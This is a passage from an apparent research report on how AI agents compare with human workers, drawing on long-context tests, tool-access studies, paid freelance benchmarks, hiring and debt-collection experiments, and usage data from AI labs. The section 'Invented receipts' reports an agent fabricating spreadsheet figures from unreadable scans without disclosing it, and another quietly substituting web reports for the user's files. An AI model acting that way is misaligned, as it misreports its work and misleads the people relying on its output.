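Later models can nearly always find a sentence if the question repeats its wording. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested models with questions that avoid the text's wording. A question might ask who has been to Dresden when the text mentions only that someone lives next to the Semper Opera House. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99 percent on short texts to 70 percent at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text accuracy.

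These limits have eased considerably. One test places eight near-identical requests and their answers in a million tokens of conversation, and the model has to reproduce one particular answer. Anthropic reported scores of 18.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and 76 percent for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A clerk could not do this without searching the file, but 76 percent is still well short of perfect.

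### The same agent with and without notes

If long contexts cause errors, an agent may do worse when given everything than when given only what it needs. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) tested this with questions about past conversations. Models received either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the model families did better with the short version, even though the long one contained the same facts.

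Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) found much the same in agents that search for information over many steps. Automatically deleting old tool results from the context raised performance by 29 percent, and adding files for the agent's notes brought the gain to 39 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from deletion, with the notes adding about 8 percent on top of it. In *Vending-Bench*, too, agents that could see more of their own history tended to do worse.

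The content of an agent's notes matters more than having notes at all. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) had agents write down general lessons from successful and failed attempts at website tasks, and look them up before the next task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 40.5 percent without memory to 48.8 percent with it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) tested the files of standing instructions that many software teams keep for their coding agents. The files tended to lower the success rate and raised costs by more than 20 percent, apparently because agents followed unnecessary instructions.

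Small losses in storing, finding and using a fact also compound. If those steps succeed 95, 90 and 95 percent of the time, the agent acts on the right fact in about 81 percent of cases. That may still be far better than a new clerk who has never seen the six years of correspondence, but it compares much less well with a colleague who handled the account throughout and knows which letters mattered.

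### Learning on the job

That colleague also has skill from practice that isn't in the letters. Using a model doesn't change its weights, so an agent on its thousandth claim has the same skill as on its first, plus whatever notes it can read. In a June 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next, who has never played.

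METR's data give a rough idea of how much familiarity with a project speeds up work. METR says its horizon is close to what a new hire or outside contractor could do, because neither its human testers nor the agents know the project beforehand. On real issues in METR's own software, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. An agent that matches the contractors could therefore struggle to replace the maintainers.

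Retraining the model on a firm's records is a crude way to teach it what they contain. Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts, such as that a certain person composed a certain piece. The models could complete the sentence, but did no better than chance when asked who had composed the piece. A model that has the same fact in its context window can usually reason from it in either direction. Training on new material can also damage older skills, and a provider that serves thousands of clients from one set of weights can't train those weights on their confidential records. For now, most of what agents learn at work is kept as text, which they have to reread every time.

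One compensation is that a lesson one agent writes down is available to all the others the same day, but this helps little with work that depends on judgment nobody has managed to write down.

### One model with and without tools

Tool access is the easiest of the three to switch off, because the experimenter only has to leave the tools out of the prompt. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored 90 percent on *SimpleQA*, while GPT-4o without search scored 38 percent. The search version had extra training for search, but better reasoning alone could not plausibly have closed the gap, because a model can't work out an obscure date it hasn't learned.

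On problems that need reasoning, tools help less when the model already does well without them. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 92.7 percent on the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, and 99.5 percent when it could run Python code. OpenAI warned against comparing the second score with those of models that had no tools.

A model without tools can't do most office work at all, so this comparison matters little there. Comparing different ways of accessing the same system is more useful.

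### Code against screen and mouse

People use most office software by looking at a screen and clicking. An agent can do the same through a program that sends the model a screenshot, clicks where the model tells it to, and then sends the next screenshot. The agent can also call the software's API, an interface through which one program sends instructions to another. Listing every overdue order might take forty clicks but only one API call.

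*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested a GPT-4o agent on copies of ordinary websites, including an online shop and a code-hosting service. The agent completed 14.8 percent of the tasks with a browser alone, 29.2 percent with APIs alone, and 38.9 percent with both. The combination worked best because some sites' APIs were badly documented or lacked functions that their pages offered.

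*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on desktop software. Giving OpenAI's o3 ready-made tools as well as a screen and mouse raised its success rate from 8.3 to 20.4 percent when it could take at most 15 steps. Claude 4 Sonnet, with up to 50 steps, improved only from 40.1 to 43.3 percent. A more capable model with plenty of steps can often complete the task by clicking. In March 2026, OpenAI reported a 75 percent success rate for GPT-5.4 on the benchmark this test was based on, compared with 72.4 percent for human testers.

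Time and cost are harder to fix, because each click needs another call to the model, with a longer history to process each time. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) found that agents took tens of minutes on desktop tasks that people finish in a few. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, and even the best agents used 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. An agent that works through the screen can therefore lose its speed advantage, which helps explain why agents write programs for almost any task when they have the choice.

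Code also keeps intermediate results out of the context window. An agent checking which of 20 employees went over their travel budget could request each person's expenses in turn, but the model would then have to read thousands of lines. If the agent instead writes a script to fetch and add up the expenses, the model reads only the names of those who overspent. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use* (2025) reports that this approach cut average token use on complex research tasks by 37 percent, from 43,588 to 27,297, and slightly improved accuracy on other tests.

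Adding tools does not always help, because each tool's description takes up space in the prompt. In the same article, Anthropic let the model search for tools as needed instead of loading a large collection at the start. Accuracy rose from 49 to 74 percent for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5 to 88.1 percent for Opus 4.5. Dividing the tools among several agents does not easily solve the problem, because Kim and colleagues found that coordination burdened teams most on tool-heavy tasks.

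The gain from tool access depends heavily on the buyer's systems. If a firm's records are available through well-documented APIs, it can get an agent that is faster, cheaper and more accurate than the same model clicking through a graphical interface. A firm with a twenty-year-old booking program may have to let the agent click through it, at roughly the pace of a human clerk.

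## Agents and people given the same paid work

A buyer can't tell from an agent's benchmark score whether hiring a person would have been better. In October 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford gave freelancers and agents the same 16 tasks. The tasks in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* cover data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and include checking attendance records, modelling share prices and designing a logo. The researchers estimate that these skills are involved in 71.9 percent of the daily tasks in 287 US occupations that use computers.

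For each task, the researchers hired three people through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and let them use any software, including AI. A tool recorded their mouse and keyboard actions across 48 runs. Four agents also did every task, for another 64 runs. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and one on Claude Sonnet 4. Programs scored the results at several checkpoints.

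The agents took 88.3 percent less time than the freelancers on tasks that both completed. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 a task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents' costs don't include anyone's time for checking the work.

### Where the time went

The agents also took 96.4 percent fewer actions. Together, the two figures imply that each recorded action took an agent about three times as long as it took a person:

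$$\frac{1-0.883}{1-0.964} = \frac{0.117}{0.036} \approx 3.3$$

So the agents finished 8.5 times faster by taking 28 times fewer actions, even though each action was slower. (The paper's introduction gives a range of "88.3–96.6% faster", but the higher figure is the reduction in actions, not time.)

The saving therefore seems to come mainly from tool access, and less from faster processing, because agents can write programs and one script can replace hundreds of clicks. The researchers put the agents' rate of program use at 93.8 percent, and the agents used programs even for slides and logos, which people make by eye.

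The factor of three depends on what counts as an action. The recorder logged people's typing a phrase at a time, but an agent could enter a whole file in one action. Human runs averaged 5,831 raw actions, which the researchers reduced to 981 by merging neighbouring keystrokes and scrolls, while agent runs averaged 34. With the raw count, an agent's action would look about 20 times slower than a person's. If the researchers had merged the human actions further, to about 300 a run, the two would look equally fast.

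Some of the saving also comes from speed. An agent that writes a 300-line file in one action takes fewer actions, but it also produces the text much faster than anyone can type, and the recordings don't show how much each effect contributes. The best evidence that tool access contributes is that agents limited to a screen and mouse were slower than people in *OSWorld-Human*.

Parallelism did not shorten the work, because each agent did its task alone, although both parallelism and copying helped to keep the price low.

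### Invented receipts

The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than the freelancers'. One task was to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. An agent that couldn't read the scans made up plausible figures and delivered the spreadsheet without disclosing that it had done so. In another task, an agent had trouble extracting numbers from company reports the user had supplied, so it used reports it found on the web instead.

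Failures of this kind take a lot of work to catch. A spreadsheet of invented figures looks as complete as a correct one, so a checker has to compare it with the bills, which means redoing much of the original job.

The freelancers also did useful things that nobody had asked for. Two of the three who designed a company web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while all of the agents' pages worked only on laptops.

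About a quarter of the human runs involved AI tools. Freelancers who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3 percent faster than those who used none, while those who handed it the whole task were 17.7 percent slower, partly because they had to check and debug the results. Going by the paper's percentages, the first group had about nine people and the second about three, and those three may also have known less about the work. Manus had failed a data analysis task because it couldn't find the right files. In a separate trial, a person found them, and Manus then finished the analysis 68.7 percent faster than a person working alone.

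### What checking does to a 90-fold speed-up

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much of the time saved by using AI is left after someone checks the work. Professionals in 44 occupations turned real pieces of their work into tasks. Other experts in each occupation then compared AI models' results with a professional's, without being told which was which. For 220 of these tasks, the professionals reported needing an average of 404 minutes, and an expert took 109 minutes to review a model's attempt.

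In the simplest arrangement, an expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's running time, $R$ the review time, $H$ the time the expert needs to do the task, and $w$ the share of attempts that are better than the professional's work. The expert can also keep trying the model until an attempt succeeds. The table gives the speed of each method relative to an expert working without AI.

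| Model | Attempts better than the professional's | Speed with no review | One attempt, then redo by hand | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models but the only one that would have slowed the expert down, while GPT-5 was the slowest and would have saved the most time. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert before review. With review included, it was only 1.18 times cheaper with one attempt and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated attempts.

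By the same formula, extra speed would add little here. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes per task, and answering instantly would have raised the gain from one attempt from 1.12-fold to only 1.14-fold. Halving the review time would have raised it to 1.32-fold, and a 70 percent success rate would have raised it to 1.72-fold. Even if every attempt had succeeded, the gain would have been only about 3.6-fold, because reviewing the work takes more than a quarter as long as doing it.

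This calculation understates the time the models save in one respect, because it assumes that the expert redoes everything that isn't better than a professional's work. When other experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". They called about 29 percent of the losing attempts bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only those, one attempt with GPT-5 would make the work roughly 2.2 times as fast. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time that firms spend reviewing people's work.

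Other omissions favour the models. The estimate doesn't include the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis, and about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing attempts were catastrophic. The prompts also contained all the background a worker would need. When the researchers cut them to 42 percent of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

These success rates date from 2025. Better models would bring the gain closer to 3.6-fold, but raising it much beyond that would require faster review.

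### Freelance projects judged as a client would

GDPval's tasks are self-contained, and many are short. The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses whole projects that freelancers had completed. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Each sample included the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. After adding projects from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240, including product designs, animated videos, architectural plans and games. The median completion time was 11.5 hours and the median cost was $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

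An agent receives the brief and the files and has to deliver the finished project. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The judges agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but two judges who each rejected 97 percent of projects at random would agree almost as often. The researchers also rechecked every piece of work that the judges had passed, which is more reassuring than the agreement rate.

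In October 2025, the best agent was Manus, with an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or 6 of the 240 projects. Those 6 made up 1.2 percent of the total price, so its successes were mostly cheaper projects. Agents did best at editing audio, making logos and advertisements, writing reports, and coding interactive charts.

The judges found poor quality in 45.6 percent of the agents' work, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7 percent, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6 percent, and inconsistencies in 14.8 percent. One video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. In some architectural projects, the house looked different from one view to the next. Agents often could not check and correct their own work, particularly when checking it meant watching a video or playing a game.

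More speed or more copies would not have fixed these problems. For example, a client who needs an eight-minute video cannot use eight-second videos, even if agents produce many of them quickly and cheaply.

Tool access might have helped a little. GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent of projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8 percent when it used a screen and mouse. This difference fits the evidence from other tests, but it amounts to only two projects.

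### From 2.5 to 41.3 percent

Scores on the index hardly changed for months. "After six months we are still seeing less than 5%," Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI told Dunham (2026), in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, published that June. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the time, 4.17 percent.

Within weeks, the record had almost quadrupled. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives scores of 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported the top score as 16.1 percent. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 percent for that model.

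Agents could already be copied, run in parallel and left to work overnight in October 2025, when they failed at least 97.5 percent of the projects, so those advantages weren't enough to make clients want their work. The rise since then can't be attributed entirely to better models, because some of it may come from better tool access, longer running times and an additional agent. For the July results, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics processor when it needed one. A second agent acted as a critic and sent work back for revision, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own results. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic helped, but didn't publish scores without it.

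Two comparisons show more clearly what the model itself contributed. The three models in the July test had much the same setup, yet Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5. It did have a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, mainly because its tokens cost more. The second comparison is between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which were equally easy to copy and could work equally long hours. Anthropic reports that 17.9 percent of Fable 5.1's projects were good enough, compared with 41.3 percent of Fable 5.2's. Fable 5.2 is also cheaper, at $40 per million output tokens instead of $50.

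This is strong evidence that the other advantages matter only if quality is high enough. They could still have contributed to the rise, because a more skilled model may gain more from advantages that its predecessors used badly. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as better at using tools, checking its own work and coordinating hundreds of other agents.

### What a higher acceptance rate saves

The judges of the original index spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each project. A client who sent every project to an agent with a 2.5 percent acceptance rate would have to check 40 projects to get one acceptable result. That would take 7.6 hours, while a freelancer could complete the median project in 11.5 hours. At a 15.8 percent acceptance rate, checking would take 72 minutes per accepted project, and at 41.3 percent it would take 28 minutes.

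Real clients would need longer to check the work, because they don't have a professional's finished version to compare it with. Checking may also get slower as agents improve, since obvious failures, such as an eight-second video, are easy to reject. Mazeika and colleagues expect judges to need more time and experience as the work becomes more complex.

Running the agent can also be expensive. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, the cost per accepted project would have been about $950, more than the freelancers' average of $633. Most projects stayed within the budget, so the actual cost was lower. At a 41.3 percent acceptance rate, the same budget would put the cost per accepted project at $363 at most.

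Letting another AI check the work would also save money, but this doesn't yet work well enough. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as the human judges did, though it ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, which is the kind of work that is still difficult for agents.

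On the index, agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken freelancers longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would have taken people hours. On GDPval, by contrast, models did best on tasks of up to two hours and got steadily worse on longer ones. METR's time horizons, which come from software tasks, may therefore be a poor predictor of how well agents do on freelance work in general.

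The automation rate also doesn't directly measure how many projects clients would give to an agent. It counts only work as good as a professional's, whatever the price, but some clients would accept a weaker logo for a tenth of the money. On the other hand, the index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, where agents might do worse.

### Professional work that a program can grade

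Human judges make the Remote Labor Index slow and expensive to run. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using projects whose results a program can check. The team, led from the University of California, Berkeley, asked professionals for completed projects that had taken them days or weeks. A task might be to rebuild an existing game in a particular program, after which a script compares the maps and characters with the original. The collection has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, and about a tenth of the tasks are public.

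When the paper came out in June, the best result was 24.0 percent, from GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex. The same model scored 23.0 percent in a simpler agent program that the researchers had written. Codex took about 390 hours to run the public tasks, and the simpler program took about 52. With the simpler program, a buyer could therefore have had the work in less than a seventh of the time, with almost no loss of quality. The extra speed did not help with the three quarters of tasks that failed with both programs. Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model affected scores about three times as much as the choice of agent program.

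About three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures in the study came from misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong approach, rather than from poor execution. When the agent lacked specialist knowledge, it tended to improvise a script instead of using the software a professional would choose. About a third of the public tasks call mainly for graphical software, but most agents seldom used it. Writing programs saved agents a great deal of time in the comparison with Upwork freelancers, but here agents sometimes wrote them to avoid work they didn't know how to do. Direct access to software helps an agent much less if it doesn't know which software the job needs.

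Scores have risen since. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for a newer set of 122 public tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first at 45.9 percent, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6 percent. Kimi took 61 hours and Opus 177 to pass the same share of tasks, which again suggests that running time is only loosely related to quality.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, an archived leaderboard with 147 tasks, also lists costs. Opus 5.5 passed 38.2 percent of the tasks for $1,340, or about $24 per passed task, and GPT-6 Sol passed 32.2 percent for $318, or about $7 per passed task. Opus passed about nine more tasks than Sol, at an extra cost of roughly $116 each. Even $116 is a low price for a project that would take a professional several days, provided the buyer can tell which results are correct.

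## Agents deployed inside firms: field experiments, usage records and surveys

In the spring of 2025, the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions randomly assigned most applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with either an AI voice agent or a human recruiter. Of 67,056 eligible applications, the firm assigned 40,103 to the agent and 13,557 to a recruiter, and let the other 13,396 applicants choose. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) analysed the results in *Voice AI in Firms*.

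The agent used the recruiters' interview guide and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants who completed the interview then took a test of language and analytical skills. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, whether a person or the agent had conducted the interview.

| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
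| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The agent's interviews led to 12 percent more offers, 18 percent more job starts and 17 percent more people still employed after a month. Of the firm's recruiters, 61 percent had expected the agent's interviews to be worse. A revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the people hired were no less productive.

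Among people who started work, 82 percent stayed for a month in both groups, so the agent didn't find workers who stay longer once they start. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports 6 percent better retention among people who started, but that figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer.

Recruiters also judged their own interviews in one group and the agent's in the other, and they may be harsher on people they have just spoken to. An additional group, with one recruiter interviewing and another deciding, would have separated this effect from the effect of using an AI interviewer. Leniency alone is unlikely to explain the result, though, because people who accepted an offer after an AI interview were also more likely to start the job.

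### Consistency, availability or capacity

Jabarian and Henkel credit the agent's consistency. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the guide's 14 topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. In this report's terms, consistency comes from copying, because every applicant gets the same interviewer, and from tirelessness, because the last call of the day is like the first. The experiment can't separate the two effects. Comparing interviews from early and late in the recruiters' shifts might do so, since fatigue should widen the agent's lead as the day goes on.

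Part of the difference may instead come from the agent's low cost. At about eight cents a minute, it is practical to let the agent finish interviews that a recruiter with a full list of calls would have good reason to cut short. Recruiters ended about 25 percent of their interviews early because the applicant seemed unsuitable, while the agent ended only 7 percent for that reason.

The agent's availability at any hour explains little of the result. Among remote applicants who were eventually hired, the median wait for an interview was 0.32 days with the agent and 0.51 days with a recruiter, a saving of less than five hours. Recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to decide on the agent's interviews, compared with 2.6 days on their own, so the delay shifted to human review. The whole process took 22 days with the agent and 19 without it, although that difference is only marginally significant.

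Availability may have mattered more to the applicants. Given a choice, 78 percent picked the agent. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that "it's always available", and suggested that applicants expected a fairer and more standardised interview. The agent's share was 82 percent among remote applicants and 69 percent among those who came to the firm's offices. Remote applicants who didn't answer the invitation got a call from the agent asking them to choose, which may have raised its share in that group. A call at any hour is less useful to people already at the offices, but most of them still chose the agent. Applicants who chose the agent had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose a recruiter.

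*Better Together* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect of capacity than the previous experiment, in which the firm offered interviews to both groups. In its experiment with 36,862 applicants, an AI interview replaced résumé screening, and the share of candidates who passed the final round rose by 20 percentage points. Few firms could afford to have staff interview everyone at that stage. But an interview reveals more than a résumé no matter who conducts it, so capacity can't explain the whole increase.

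Price wasn't a strong reason to use the agent in the Philippines either. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview there costs about $2.48 with a recruiter and between $1.30 and $3.03 with the agent, plus a setup fee for the agent. At rich-country wages, a recruiter's interview costs $6.37, so the agent would be cheaper at any price in that range.

### Customer calls

Debt collection is harder than interviewing, because the caller has to persuade someone to pay. *How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human callers who contacted borrowers about late payments, partly through a randomised experiment. The AI callers were substantially less effective. Handing the calls to people after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers whom AI had called first had repaid 1 percent less of the original late payment.

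Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise made to an AI may feel less binding. An AI caller can ring thousands of borrowers at once and never gets discouraged, but neither advantage helps much if borrowers don't feel bound by what they promise it. The follow-up lasted a year, so the calls date from 2024 or earlier, and newer voice agents may do better.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers, some of whom received a program that suggested replies but left them in charge of the conversation. The employer introduced the program in stages, so the study could compare workers who had it with colleagues who didn't yet. Those with the program resolved 15 percent more issues an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality, while the best workers became slightly faster but the quality of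 their work fell slightly.

That pattern is consistent with an advantage from copying, since the program was trained on earlier conversations and could give newcomers good answers drawn from them. The study doesn't test parallelism or tirelessness, because people working shifts, each with a limited number of chats, still handled every customer.

### Coding agents and output

When Cursor, a program for writing code, made its agent the default way to generate code, the change created something close to an experiment. *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (Sarkar 2025) found that companies already using Cursor then merged 39 percent more changes into their software, relative to companies that hadn't yet adopted it. Tool access probably accounts for some of the gain, because an agent can edit several files and run commands, which a tool that only suggests the next lines can't do.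 But companies chose when to adopt Cursor, models improved over the same period, and a count of merged changes doesn't measure their value.

A randomised trial with early-2025 tools had the opposite result. METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

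When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Hours also became hard to count when one developer ran several agents at once. Timing one task at a time can measure speed, but it leaves out the work other agents finish in the meantime, so it tends to underestimate the benefit of parallelism.

### How long agents run and when people step in

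People seldom have an agent work for even an hour at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. The 99.9th percentile rose from less than 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026.

These records cover only interactive sessions, so they leave out unattended jobs, where tirelessness would matter most. A short stretch can also reflect speed or parallelism, because a faster model, or one that divides the job among several agents, finishes sooner.

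Anthropic argues that its agents could work independently for longer than people allow. The longest stretches of independent work grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' trust and habits also limit how long agents run. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. The staff data are weaker evidence, because better models could have produced both changes.

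Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. They had moved from checking every step to intervening occasionally, roughly as the chaining model of Demirer and colleagues predicts for reliable AI. The comparison is between different people, though, and those who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

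The reasons for stopping are a better guide to the separate advantages. In 32 percent of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. When the agent stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent), and in 12 percent of cases it needed a password or other access. So missing knowledge held agents up more often than slowness did, and some of their tool access still depended on a person granting it. Claude itself classified the sessions, so the exact shares are uncertain.

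Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, up to April 2026, and put users' average time with Claude Code at 20 hours a week. That is half of a normal working week, but about an eighth of the 168 hours an agent could work each week.

### Inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Companies that build AI use agents more heavily than other firms do. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the humans.

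Agents ran for an average of about 25 hours per researcher per day. This could mean three agents during office hours or one agent around the clock, so the average doesn't show how much comes from parallelism and how much from tirelessness. OpenAI also found that a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once, so parallelism must account for some of the increase. People still step in often. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention.

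A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23 percent in March. As on the Remote Labor Index, most of the improvement probably comes from greater skill.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Training runs can last for weeks, and people are bad at watching for rare faults, so monitoring suits a worker that doesn't tire. But monitoring is also a narrower job than writing serving code, which may explain the higher success rate just as well. A researcher who relied on repeated attempts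 at the serving code would have to check about four for each usable one.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in August. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but a firm that mainly wanted to save on salaries would hardly spend this much, so OpenAI is buying more research from the same people.

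It is harder to say whether OpenAI gets more research. The company reported a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but it also had much more compute to run them on. The clearest sign of displacement, though a small one, is that researchers now ask each other for less technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours for such questions. An agent with knowledge of the internal systems that answers immediately has taken over some of that work, without anyone necessarily losing a job.

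Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. If those 88 percent took as much human time as before and the rest took none, each person could handle only about 14 percent more changes. The actual gain depends on how much time people spend on each change, which the 88 percent figure doesn't measure.

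OpenAI counted tasks of a certain length that researchers had chosen to give to agents, while Google counted code changes of every kind, so Google's figure and OpenAI's 46 percent don't conflict.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's progress. AI could be a major factor without speeding up progress if it made up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. The interview gives one executive's judgement, whereas the October report rests on measurements.

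### Why firms say they use agents

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly why they use agents. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had put agents into use and surveyed 306 people who build them, 86 of whom had a system in production or on trial. Among those with deployed agents, 80 percent wanted higher productivity and 72 percent wanted to reduce the hours people spend on tasks. Only 12 percent mentioned reducing risk. Any of the six advantages could raise productivity, so these answers don't show which of them firms want.

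Two thirds of the deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17 percent had no set limit. In 15 of the 20 teams' projects, the agent could work in the background, and some of these agents handled requests in hourly or overnight batches. The other five had to respond in real time, including voice agents, for which delay was the main difficulty.

Speed may still matter. Teams whose agents took minutes said the agents were still about ten times faster than people. These buyers would probably accept an agent half as fast, but perhaps not one as slow as a person. Once an agent is much faster than the person it replaces, more speed seems to add little value, which fits the advice to use fast mode only for urgent work.

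Some teams also described a shortage of staff. One used an agent to prepare requests for insurance approval, which clinicians otherwise had to do on top of treating patients. In such cases, the firm benefits because agents can be copied, which adds labor it couldn't easily recruit. The price of the agent mattered less. Teams that worked with doctors or senior engineers called the running costs negligible compared with the experts' pay, and picked the most capable model they could get.

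Firms deliberately left other advantages unused. In 68 percent of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 percent relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Reliability was the most common difficulty, so teams gave up long unattended runs to get work they could trust. Copying was also limited, as some teams kept old models running because a newer one broke the instructions and tests built around the old one.

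Pan and colleagues found that 83 percent of respondents who had compared agents with other software or with people doing the work preferred the agents. The selection of systems and respondents weakens this evidence, because the study covered systems that firms had kept and found many respondents through the researchers' own professional networks and at events for agent developers. A firm that tried an agent and went back to its staff would probably not appear in the sample.

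## Case reports of very large projects done by agents

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that 16 agents had written a C compiler in two weeks. A compiler turns code that people can read into instructions a processor can run, and C is the main language of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* puts the cost at just under $20,000 for nearly 2,000 agent sessions. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code, passes 99 percent of the tests in most standard test suites, and can build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor.

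### How 16 agents shared one program

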